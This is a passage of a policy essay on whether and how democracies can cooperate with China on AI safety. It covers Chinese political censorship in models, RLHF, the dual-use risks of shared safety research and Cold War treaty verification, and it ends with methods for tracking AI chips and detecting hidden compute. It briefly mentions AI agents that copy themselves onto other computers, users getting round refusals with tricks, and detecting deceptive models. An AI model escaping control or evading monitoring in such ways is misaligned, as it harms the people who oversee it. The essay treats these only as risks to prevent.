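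The most detailed evidence for its concern comes from *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). The Human Rights Foundation paid for the report, so the two organisations are not independent sources. Ryan and colleagues found that AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China, although companies still employ people to catch what it misses. Police use AI to identify suspects, courts use it to draft documents and recommend sentences, and some prisons use it to monitor inmates' faces. Because the market for language models in Uyghur and Tibetan is too small to interest companies, the state pays for them so that it can monitor what people say in those languages.

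Companies usually call a model safe if it won't help users commit crimes or harm themselves. ASPI's *‘AI safety’ needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* argues that safety should also include protection from governments. It proposes that democracies refuse to buy politically filtered models, require companies to disclose hidden filters, restrict exports of surveillance technology and agree on global standards that ban undisclosed political censorship.

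China has already written its own definition of safety into technical rules. Under a national standard issued in 2025, a company must test its model on questions that cover 31 kinds of risk. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The risks include terrorism and obscenity, but the largest group is content that violates "core socialist values". The test questions in a companion dataset include how to plan a peaceful demonstration and how citizens can criticise government policy without breaking the law.

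Suppose the two governments created a common safety score by combining their tests. As an invented example, the combined test might have 500 questions that a model is supposed to refuse, 400 about weapons and cyberattacks and 100 about Chinese politics. A model that refuses all 400 dangerous questions but answers the political ones, such as how to hold a demonstration, scores 80% and fails. A model that refuses every political question but gives useful answers to 25 of the dangerous ones scores 95% and passes. An American company that wanted the certificate would have to train its model to censor political answers. The second model would be released with a safety label even though it did worse on the weapons and cyberattack questions, the only ones that both countries have reason to care about.

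Mutual recognition of test results would be a subtler problem. If Washington accepted Chinese certificates, it would be endorsing models that censor, even if it censored nothing itself. Ryan and colleagues gave Chinese models photographs of subjects like the Tiananmen protests and found that some refused to describe them or left out the sensitive details, even when American providers ran the models. So the censorship was partly inside the models and would remain wherever they were used. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) raises a similar concern about the global AI alliance that China launched that month.

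Democratic governments can also give the word "safe" a political meaning. Ryan and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order by Trump called for AI free from "ideological bias", and that his administration dropped civil-rights protections from its approach. The US government does not jail people for asking about demonstrations, but both governments could abuse a shared standard that left "safe" undefined.

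A narrow agreement can avoid most of this. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that wants to stop superintelligence development, quotes Xi's call for measures "to forestall loss of control". American and Chinese engineers could test whether an agent copies itself onto other computers without agreeing on what a chatbot may say. They should publish a separate result for each danger, because in a single score, good behaviour in one category can offset bad behaviour in another. Beijing Review (2026), a state magazine, has proposed a much wider programme that includes joint ethical review and content labelling, where political rules would be hardest to keep out.

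### What an extra demand costs

ASPI's proposals would be good policy for democracies to adopt among themselves, but making them conditions for a bargain with Beijing could easily prevent one. People's Daily Online's *AI for Good* (2026) already accuses American institutions and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation". Beijing would probably treat a clause against political censorship as an attack on the Party's rule. That makes it a much bigger demand than the one in 1973 to let some Soviet Jews emigrate.

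The loss can be roughly estimated from the first deal used to illustrate the break-even condition, which was worth 5 units to the democracy if both sides kept it. If we ignore cheating and assume a 60% chance that Beijing would sign the plain deal, that offer is worth 3 units on average. Suppose the chance falls to 20% if Washington also demands the release of prisoners. The offer with the demand is then better only if the releases are worth more than 10 units, twice as much as the deal itself. If the chance falls only to 50%, the releases need to be worth more than 1 unit. So a modest demand that Beijing might grant can be worth making, but a sweeping one usually prevents the deal without freeing anyone.

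Some people make demands because they expect a refusal. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1988) claimed that Jackson and his aide Richard Perle thought they would gain from linkage either way, because they would win a victory for human rights if Moscow let Jews emigrate and block a trade deal they disliked if it refused. Jackson himself said that real détente required freer movement of people, and he may have believed this while also welcoming the chance to block the deal. An official who proposes human-rights conditions for an AI hotline should be able to say whether she would sign the hotline agreement if Beijing met them.

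Asking without setting a condition risks much less. An American president could privately ask Xi to release the lawyers Xu Zhiyong and Ding Jiaxi, as Reagan asked for the Pentecostals, and still open the incident channel if Xi said no. The president could also make human-rights demands a condition for something China wants and the United States can withhold without serious harm to itself, such as the tariff reductions in the September package. Beijing might retaliate, as it has in earlier trade disputes, but the incident channel would not depend on the outcome.

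### Chips for the Gulf monarchies

American policy towards the Gulf makes it harder to insist on human-rights conditions only for China. In May 2025 Trump and the ruler of the United Arab Emirates announced plans for one of the world's largest AI data-centre campuses, in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia's state-owned Humain. The department required both companies to meet strict security and reporting rules but announced no human-rights conditions.

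The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are both authoritarian states. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced 43 people to life in prison after a mass trial of dissidents. The chairman of the AI company G42, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser, so the company is close to the state's security services. Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, and Saudi courts have sentenced people to decades in prison for posts on social media.

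Supporters of the sales can point out that neither monarchy is a rival of the United States, that neither has camps on the scale of Xinjiang's, and that both might buy Chinese technology if Washington turned them away. The first and last points concern American power. They may justify the sales, but they do not show that the sales would aid repression less than a hotline with Beijing would. Advanced chips can run the systems police use to search messages and recognise faces, whereas a warning about a runaway AI agent is of almost no use to the police. Anyone who objects to the hotline because of how the Chinese government treats its people should object more strongly to selling the chips without conditions.

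The same test applies to companies. In a memo to staff that Wired reported in July 2025, Amodei said that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf, although the returns would probably enrich dictators. He still opposed large training centres there because they would give authoritarian governments the means to build AI. One can dispute whether taking the money was right, but he did distinguish between paying a repressive government and giving it a new capability.

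If the United States wants to attach human-rights demands to AI deals, chip sales are a better place for them than safety talks. Buyers want the chips badly and will need new ones every few years, and the Commerce Department already inspects how buyers use them. A licence could bar the police and intelligence services from using the data centres to track critics, and Washington could refuse the next shipment if they did. American chip companies would lose some sales, possibly to a rival supplier.

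## What shared safety work gives the other side

A democracy that does AI safety research with Chinese engineers can strengthen a rival, or the rival's police, even if nobody breaks a promise. A method that gives developers better control of a model usually works for whatever they want from it, and some developers answer to a government that wants a stronger army and silence about its crimes. Such a risk is easier to see with imported chips, which a government can use for its police as well as its hospitals, than with research meant to stop AI systems from doing harm.

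Sharing knowledge affects when a deal is worth signing, because the democracy can't take that knowledge back, even from a rival that keeps every promise. In the break-even condition, this loss therefore belongs in h, the harm that a deal does whether or not the rival cheats. The democracy loses L, its place in the race, only if the rival cheats undetected. If the deal in the first example also gave away know-how worth 2 units, h would rise from 1 to 3, and the break-even chance of cheating would fall from one third to one fifth. How much a deal gives away depends on the kind of research.

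### How a model learns to refuse

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a safety method with many other uses. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text. It can then continue almost any passage, including instructions for making a nerve agent, but it is bad at doing what users ask. Developers use RLHF to make the model better at following requests and less likely to produce dangerous text.

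They have the model write two answers to the same request and ask people which one they prefer. From many thousands of these choices, they train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as those people would. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other has an 88% chance. The developers then adjust the original model in many small steps so that its answers score higher. They also penalise it for straying too far from its earlier way of writing, because otherwise it may produce strange text that scores well but nobody would like.

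Suppose a user asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen. If the people comparing answers during training prefer a refusal, refusals score higher and the model learns to refuse. When a question is ordinary, the same people prefer clear and accurate answers, so the same training also makes the model a better assistant. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

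Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can train a model to refuse political questions as well as requests for help with weapons. If a Chinese company tells its raters to prefer refusals to questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the model will learn to refuse those questions. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation that does much work for the Pentagon, points out that RLHF can teach a model the Communist Party's ideology as well as it can teach freedom and equality. China's 2025 standard for testing models gives companies there a strong reason to use RLHF for political censorship.

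It is too late to keep RLHF from China, since researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in 2017. Whether to share improvements to it is a harder question. American researchers want refusals that users can't get around with a trick, and DeepSeek's models did very badly on this in the American government's tests. Sturdier refusals would protect Americans from someone who wants a Chinese model's help with a cyberattack, but they would also stop a student in Chengdu from using the same sort of trick to ask about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

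Some of the safety research that scientists now consider most urgent could also help an authoritarian state censor and surveil people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for ways to remove dangerous knowledge from openly released models so that it is hard to train back in. A method that removes knowledge about pathogens might also remove the history of the Tiananmen massacre, and people outside China who downloaded the model would find it hard to restore. The Consensus also asks for tools that trace the actions of AI agents to whoever is behind them. Investigators need such tools after a cyberattack, but police could also use them to find the author of a satirical video.

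### Other ways safety research helps a rival

A safety test can also serve as training material. To measure how well a model can hack, researchers write hacking tasks and a program that checks whether the model has succeeded. A developer needs the same two things to train a model to hack. RAND gives this as an example of safety work that a rival could repurpose.

RAND also worries about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Researchers pursue it mainly to tell whether a model is safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs. Efficiency matters most to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese companies are under American export controls.

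Making an AI system safer can also lead its owner to use it in more dangerous places. RAND compares sharing safety technology to giving someone seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage them to drive faster. An army that doesn't trust an AI system to choose targets might start using it once it fails less often. If joint research halved the failure rate but the army then used the system three times as often, accidents would rise by half. But the argument would count equally against making American systems safer, and nobody knows how much more an army would use a system that failed less often. The argument is strongest for military systems, which is a reason to exclude them from joint work on reliability.

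### Rating the risks

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) assesses areas of safety research against four risks of cooperation. Cooperation could advance AI in general, including abilities that a government would prefer nobody else to have. It could help a rival catch up. It could expose secrets about things other than AI, such as the details of a power grid needed to estimate what an AI attack would do to it. And it could give a rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

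They then rated four areas of research against each risk.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
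| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a rule on when a company should report an incident. They have the lowest ratings because they mostly contain what everyone involved already knows. They can also cover sensitive matters without giving details. For instance, two governments could agree on standards for protecting a model from theft while keeping their own security arrangements secret.

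Verification researchers look for ways to check claims, such as how much compute a company says it used to train a model. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can work on this together because a better way to measure compute does not make anyone's model more capable, and because the parties can decide in advance what a check will reveal. They cite the precedent of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. But engineers who design checks for chips may have to discuss how those chips work, and inspectors in a data centre will see its security systems. A government could also hide a backdoor in a checking tool and use it to fake compliance. To guard against this, Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders who find flaws in it.

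Evaluations, which test what a model can do, are harder to share. To find the limits of a model's abilities, testers need techniques for getting its best performance. One such technique, telling the model to "think step by step", greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built it into their products. Tests of whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons also draw on expert knowledge of those weapons. Sharing tests for false or biased answers carries much less risk.

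Shared infrastructure ranges from testing software to a jointly owned data centre. Testing software is fairly safe to share, and Britain's AI Safety Institute has published its own, called Inspect. A joint data centre is more dangerous because a partner could use its computers to train a harmful model.

None of the ratings is higher than moderate, which suggests that rivals could work together to some extent in every area. But the ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits. Protocols may be the safest thing to share partly because they contribute the least. The framework also covers only what governments might do to each other, not how cooperation might affect people in China. A protocol that left "safe" undefined would score well on all four risks and could still spread Chinese rules on political speech.

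*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* is more optimistic than Bucknall and colleagues were. It says that sharing much of what safety researchers learn often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". Its priorities include more demanding tests of hacking ability and studies of how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, both in the area that Bucknall and colleagues rated as harder. The two works are not independent, since Bucknall contributed to the Consensus and one of his co-authors was a lead writer. But the contributors also included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance, which have commercial secrets to protect, and the Consensus makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

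It also finds that new models have increased the number of flaws people find in some critical software by more than 1,000%, which is a reason for more caution. When models could barely hack, sharing a good hacking test gave the other side little help. Now the test could help a developer train a system that attacks real networks, so "moderate" looks too low for this kind of test.

### The locks on American warheads

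American officials faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that stops anyone without the right code from setting it off. The papers in the Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) show that John F. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, drew up a crash programme in June 1962 to fit PALs to American nuclear weapons in Europe. Many of those weapons were on allied bases, and Washington wanted to ensure that nobody could use one without the president's permission.

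The United States also shared basic designs for the locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. A Soviet warhead fired by accident or by a rogue officer could have killed Americans and started a war. Sharing the designs carried little risk, since a lock did not make a warhead more powerful. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked, as Bucknall and colleagues note.

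The United States had helped France and Russia with delicate matters of nuclear security, but after the attacks of September 2001, George W. Bush's administration considered sharing permissive action links (PALs), which are locks on nuclear weapons, with Pakistan and decided against it, according to a New York Times report quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007). RAND reports that American policymakers feared a seatbelt effect, in which Pakistan would feel safer with locks on its weapons and keep them closer to readiness, increasing the overall danger. The Times also reported that Pakistani officials suspected any American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Chinese engineers might have the same suspicion about American safety software.

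RAND concludes that earlier contact between experts made cooperation with the Soviet Union possible, and that a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour it. It therefore recommends that American specialists meet Chinese ones now, so that they know and partly trust each other before an emergency. They could start by discussing risk-management rules, incident reporting and "red lines", and avoid technical matters.

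Jeffrey Ding, a critic of Anthropic's case for a long American lead, puts more weight on the technology's complexity. His study of American nuclear safety cooperation, *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), compares dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises it, a government can share a simple device by describing it, but sharing a complex one requires engineers from both sides to work closely together. Each side then risks exposing secrets, so they need a high degree of trust.

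By Ding's test, many AI safety methods are harder to share than the early locks. The idea behind RLHF can be explained in a page, but using it well on a frontier model takes skill built through long practice and many failed experiments. PALs are also an unusually favourable precedent because a lock only restricts a weapon, while RLHF makes a model more useful as well as safer. The precedent best fits narrow safeguards, such as a way to shut down an agent that has copied itself onto other computers.

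### Whether any contact leaks too much

A sceptic can accept all these distinctions and still argue that they will fail in practice, because engineers don't separate what they know so neatly. The questions an engineer asks at a workshop on testing may reveal what her company is building and where it is stuck. Hearing that an approach failed can save a competitor months. China's National Intelligence Law also requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese engineer might not be free to keep a confidence even if she wanted to.

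Microsoft's experience in China gives this argument some support. In 1998 it opened a research laboratory in Beijing under Kai-Fu Lee, who much later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Bucknall and colleagues write that foreign ventures of this kind significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry. But they also credit the laboratory with deep residual networks, a 2015 design that greatly advanced AI research everywhere, including in the United States, where companies also benefited.

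The usual reply to sceptics is that much safety research is already public. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-authors. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading Chinese research institute, tests for severe risks with methods that British and American testers also use. An official meeting would add little to what Chinese engineers can already read.

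A sceptic can reasonably reply that if Chinese engineers can already read the published work, a meeting gives them only unpublished work, which is what the United States wants to protect. But Chinese developers may not lack knowledge. The same paper reports that they know about tests for dangerous abilities but have not systematically adopted them. If so, a meeting would be useful for getting a commitment to run the tests, which American officials can ask for without revealing a new method.

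RAND considers a broader argument against secrecy, that China's skilled researchers will sooner or later discover most of what American ones do. It grants that this is partly true but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* puts models that anyone can download 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced ones, so many secrets are probably short-lived. But if AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, as Amodei claims, a lead of the same length is worth more. If research now moves twice as fast, a six-month lead could be worth a year of progress at the old speed.

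*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) argues that joint safety research might succeed even if other attempts at cooperation fail, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. It suggests starting by bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums. The argument is sound for research on preventing loss of control, but it doesn't apply to every kind of safety research. The American military, for example, doesn't want Chinese drones to become more reliable.

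### From incident warnings to chips

What a democracy can share with Beijing depends on how Beijing could use it, whether the democracy would also benefit from that use, and whether the democracy could limit the damage if it had misjudged. Incident warnings are the easiest to share by these criteria and chips the hardest, though this ranking of risk doesn't measure how much each item would improve safety.

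Incident warnings come first because the sender controls what they disclose and the receiver's response usually helps both countries. If an American agent has copied itself onto servers in Shenzhen, only people in China can switch those servers off, and they can do so without knowing how the agent's developer trained it. A warning does reveal that the developer has such a system and has lost control of it. It could also expose a new method of attack, so the sender should leave out details that an attacker could copy, at least until the makers of the vulnerable software have fixed it.

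Test procedures set out when a company should test a model, who does the testing and which results should stop a release. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange practices of this kind. RAND places procedures among the least risky topics, as do Bucknall and colleagues. The United States might also learn from China, whose AI regulations already require companies to report incidents, while American officials have been unsure how best to design such a rule.

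Procedures rank below warnings because they can help a company release a product with more confidence, and because governments can write political demands into them. Reliability would be a good subject to begin with. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found common ground on nearly every major risk, including poor reliability. Overlap was weak only on privacy, so procedures that involve users' data need particular care. The documents date from 2024 or earlier, and Trump has since revoked one of the main American ones, an executive order by Biden.

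The questions in a hacking or weapons test are much more sensitive than the procedure for running it, and rank just below model internals in sensitivity. Each government can write its own questions, keep them secret and tell the other only how the models did. Secrecy also protects the test, because questions that circulate can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score.

Joint verification research is a little riskier than sharing test procedures, because it requires engineers to discuss hardware and data centres. But it may be worth more in the long run, because limits on development depend on it. American and Soviet scientists did such research together in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods. Two years later, a treaty limiting the size of such tests came into force. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States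 and China prepare for verification by telling each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. Sharing locations reveals fairly little, because the largest data centres are hard to hide from satellites. News of a more capable model might reassure a rival that had feared something worse, or it might make the rival speed up, so the two governments should start with locations.

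Countries should mostly avoid sharing model internals, which include a model's weights (the numbers it has learned), the details of its training and discoveries about how it works. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, strip out its safeguards and train it further, and the developer can't get the copy back. If Chinese testers need to examine an American model, they can send it a limited number of questions while it stays on the developer's computers. Some discoveries are still worth sharing. A reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its developers would make every country safer, as long as it did not also show how to build a stronger model.

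Chips rank last because they make any use of AI cheaper, including military planning and mass surveillance, and the seller can't confine them to safety work. Joint research doesn't require China to own more of them, since Chinese scientists could run their experiments in a data centre that both sides supervise. A democracy should guard the weights of a complete frontier model at least as closely as chips, because people can copy weights without limit, while a supplier can stop selling chips. But most exchanges about model internals would concern particular findings. These exchanges rank above chips because some of the findings would make Chinese models safer, which extra chips would not do.

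## How to hold an authoritarian government to its promise

A limit on AI development does little good if neither government can tell whether the other is keeping it. Two Cold War arms treaties show how much this matters. Moscow secretly broke one for some seventeen years and carried out the other in front of American inspectors.

### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why governments ever fight. War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so there should usually be a peaceful settlement that leaves both better off. One of his explanations is the commitment problem. No court or police force can force governments to keep their promises, so a government keeps a promise only while doing so suits it. If one side will later have both the power and a reason to break a deal, the other can foresee this and refuse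 to sign, even when the current terms are good.

Fearon's main example is a shift in power. A rising state may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but it will have little reason to keep the promise once it is strong. The same problem arises when governments bargain over something that is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he said he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused because they feared he would use the islands to press for more, and he invaded.

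A mutual limit on AI is especially hard to enforce. If Washington stopped training larger models while Beijing secretly continued, Beijing would gain the systems that would make it hardest to punish. Chinese officials can make the same argument about Washington.

Checks help by changing what a cheat can expect. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats unnoticed and loses K if the other side finds out, because the other side then imposes sanctions or goes back to racing. If the chance of discovery is p, the government does better to keep its promise when

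pK > (1 − p)G, or p > G / (G + K)

With G at 10 and K at 30, a 25% chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, so inspectors can deter a government even if they would probably miss its cheating. But if secret progress would give the cheating government a decisive lead, G might be 100, and the required chance rises to 77%. Late discovery also weakens deterrence, because K shrinks if the government has already become too strong to punish. Good checks expose some breaches and deter others, and both effects lower the probability of undetected cheating, which is an input to the break-even condition.

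### Whether closed states break more promises

A democratic government that breaks a treaty has to hide the breach from reporters, courts and legislators as well as from the other side. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and planned to make a more potent strain of anthrax. The government called this defensive research, but some experts thought it came close to violating the ban on biological weapons. No Soviet newspaper could have printed such a story about its own government. Press scrutiny is slow and unreliable, though, as the long concealments over Katyn and the Libyan renditions show.

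Some autocrats are punished at home for breaking public commitments, as the American political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). This punishment is called an audience cost. Voters impose it in democracies. In many dictatorships, senior party members or officers can impose it, provided that they are able to act together against the leader and that foreigners can see they are able to. Weeks compared military disputes across types of government and found that threats from one-party states were about as credible as threats from democracies. Threats from personal dictators, who control the careers of everyone who might remove them, were less credible.

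China is a one-party state, but Xi abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018, began a third term as party leader in 2022 and has purged senior generals. His colleagues are probably less able to punish him than Weeks's category implies. Her evidence also concerns public threats, whereas the worry about an AI agreement is that China would break it secretly. The officials who know about a secret programme have usually approved it. A domestic audience may therefore discourage Xi from openly abandoning a treaty, but it would do little to stop him from building a hidden data centre.

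### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union was one of its main sponsors. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

When the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, the Soviet Union was expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose work officials presented as civilian drug and vaccine research. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in 220 days of wartime mobilisation. Scientists also weaponised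 plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year but could not prove them, and some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. The KGB took the hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples that showed the victims had inhaled the spores.

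Outsiders learned the extent of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. Britain and the United States then pressed Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four sites, where their hosts were evasive. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk. The same year, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

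Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its own good faith. Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, but Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were still running one in secret, and at least some of them thought they were keeping up with a rival.

### A treaty with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, covered ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline in mid-1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

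Inspectors first counted the missiles at their bases and later watched crews burn, crush or blow them up. Each country could also make short-notice visits, starting at 20 a year and falling to 10, for a total of up to 185 over thirteen years. In all, the two sides made hundreds of inspections. Each also kept a permanent team at the gate of a missile plant in the other country. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made the SS-25, a permitted missile with a stage that closely resembled one in the banned SS-20. The Americans therefore installed an X-ray machine that could show the difference without revealing the rest of the design.

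Gorbachev's government carried out this missile treaty while its scientists were still working on biological weapons, which another treaty banned. Regime type can't explain why it kept one treaty and broke the other. The obvious difference is that only the missile treaty provided for inspections, but that isn't the only difference. Gorbachev wanted to be rid of the missiles, and missiles are easier to count than vats of bacteria, which could also be used to make vaccine. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the biological weapons treaty, arguing that they would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. AI resembles biology in that the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one.

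The missile treaty failed later. Its inspections ended, as planned, in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. According to American intelligence, Russia had fired the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over a short distance from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied the charge and made accusations of its own. By 2017 American officials said that Russia had deployed the missile.

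American intelligence detected Russia's breach of the INF Treaty without inspectors, but five years of complaints did not reverse it. The United States left in August 2019, with Trump also objecting that the treaty left China free to build the missiles it banned. Discovery deters a government only if it expects the other side to respond, and Russia evidently judged the consequences bearable. An AI agreement should therefore specify in advance what follows from a breach. It should also count related activities together, so that a developer cannot split one forbidden training run into several permitted ones.

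### When the democracy leaves

Iran agreed in July 2015 to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. It shipped out about 98% of its enriched uranium, put thousands of centrifuges in storage and let the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor what remained. On 8 May 2018 Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal and restoring sanctions, although the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was meeting its commitments.

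Trump objected that important limits would expire after ten to fifteen years and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. These were serious complaints about the terms, but not evidence that Iran had cheated. Iran kept to the limits for about another year before it began to exceed them, and by April 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Together with Gaddafi's fate, this gives any government that Washington asks for concessions good reason to ask what the next president will do.

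Elections also make it hard for democracies to commit, because a new leader can abandon a predecessor's deal. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that a future president could revoke the nuclear deal "with the stroke of a pen". A ratified treaty gives only somewhat more protection, since Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty without asking the Senate. Democracies are more likely than closed states to abandon a promise openly, which at least tells the other side that it is free to respond. But China would still be foolish to give up anything it could not quickly recover.

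Both governments risk less by agreeing to pause AI training than by agreeing to destroy missiles, because a developer can restart a paused training run within days, whereas nobody can reassemble a crushed missile. But either government can also leave the agreement more easily. Requiring several months' notice of withdrawal, as the missile treaty did, would help if each side could see that the other was not restarting before the notice period ended.

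### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides an inspector's job into establishing that a government is using its known computers as it claims and establishing that it has no others. The second task is harder because inspectors can't put sensors in a building they haven't found.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines and memory they need, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal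 where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of large data centres had located only 15% of the chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of twenty methods and finds that a register of chips would need engineering work but no new science. It finds the same for a way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip registered in Singapore could not pass this test from Shanghai. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The test works only on chips that can answer it, so it would miss older chips and any that a government had made in secret.

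Satellites can spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment. In the one analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measurement. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Records of electricity use have the same weakness, because millions of ordinary businesses draw as much power as a small data centre. If a government deliberately hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice.

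An H100 chip can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a site with 10,000 H100s hidden from satellites would take about 29 days to perform 10^25 calculations, the level at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Proposals for international limits set ceilings anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27. The site would reach the lowest in less than three days but would need nearly eight years to reach the highest. Satellites can therefore help enforce a high ceiling today, but not a low one.

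The ceiling also has to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If efficiency improves tenfold in a year, as some estimates suggest, a model that needs 10,000 chips now will need 1,000 next year, and its data centre will be hard to tell from a supermarket.

At a known site, a sensor on a chip's power supply can show what kind of work the chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) took readings from a single Nvidia chip as it trained language models, ran finished ones or did unrelated calculations. From five seconds of data, his method told these apart with 97% accuracy, even when the models were new to it. Such readings are harder for the owner to fake than a report from the chip's own software. But a test on one chip in a laboratory doesn't show that the method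 would work in a data centre whose owner controls the building and wants to deceive the inspectors.

Using power draw to tell how much computing took place is harder. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (November 2026) calls it an open question how tightly such measurements can limit hidden work, and derives an upper bound on that work. Even small errors matter at large sites. If inspectors can estimate how much power a site should be using only to within 5%, the owner of 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000.

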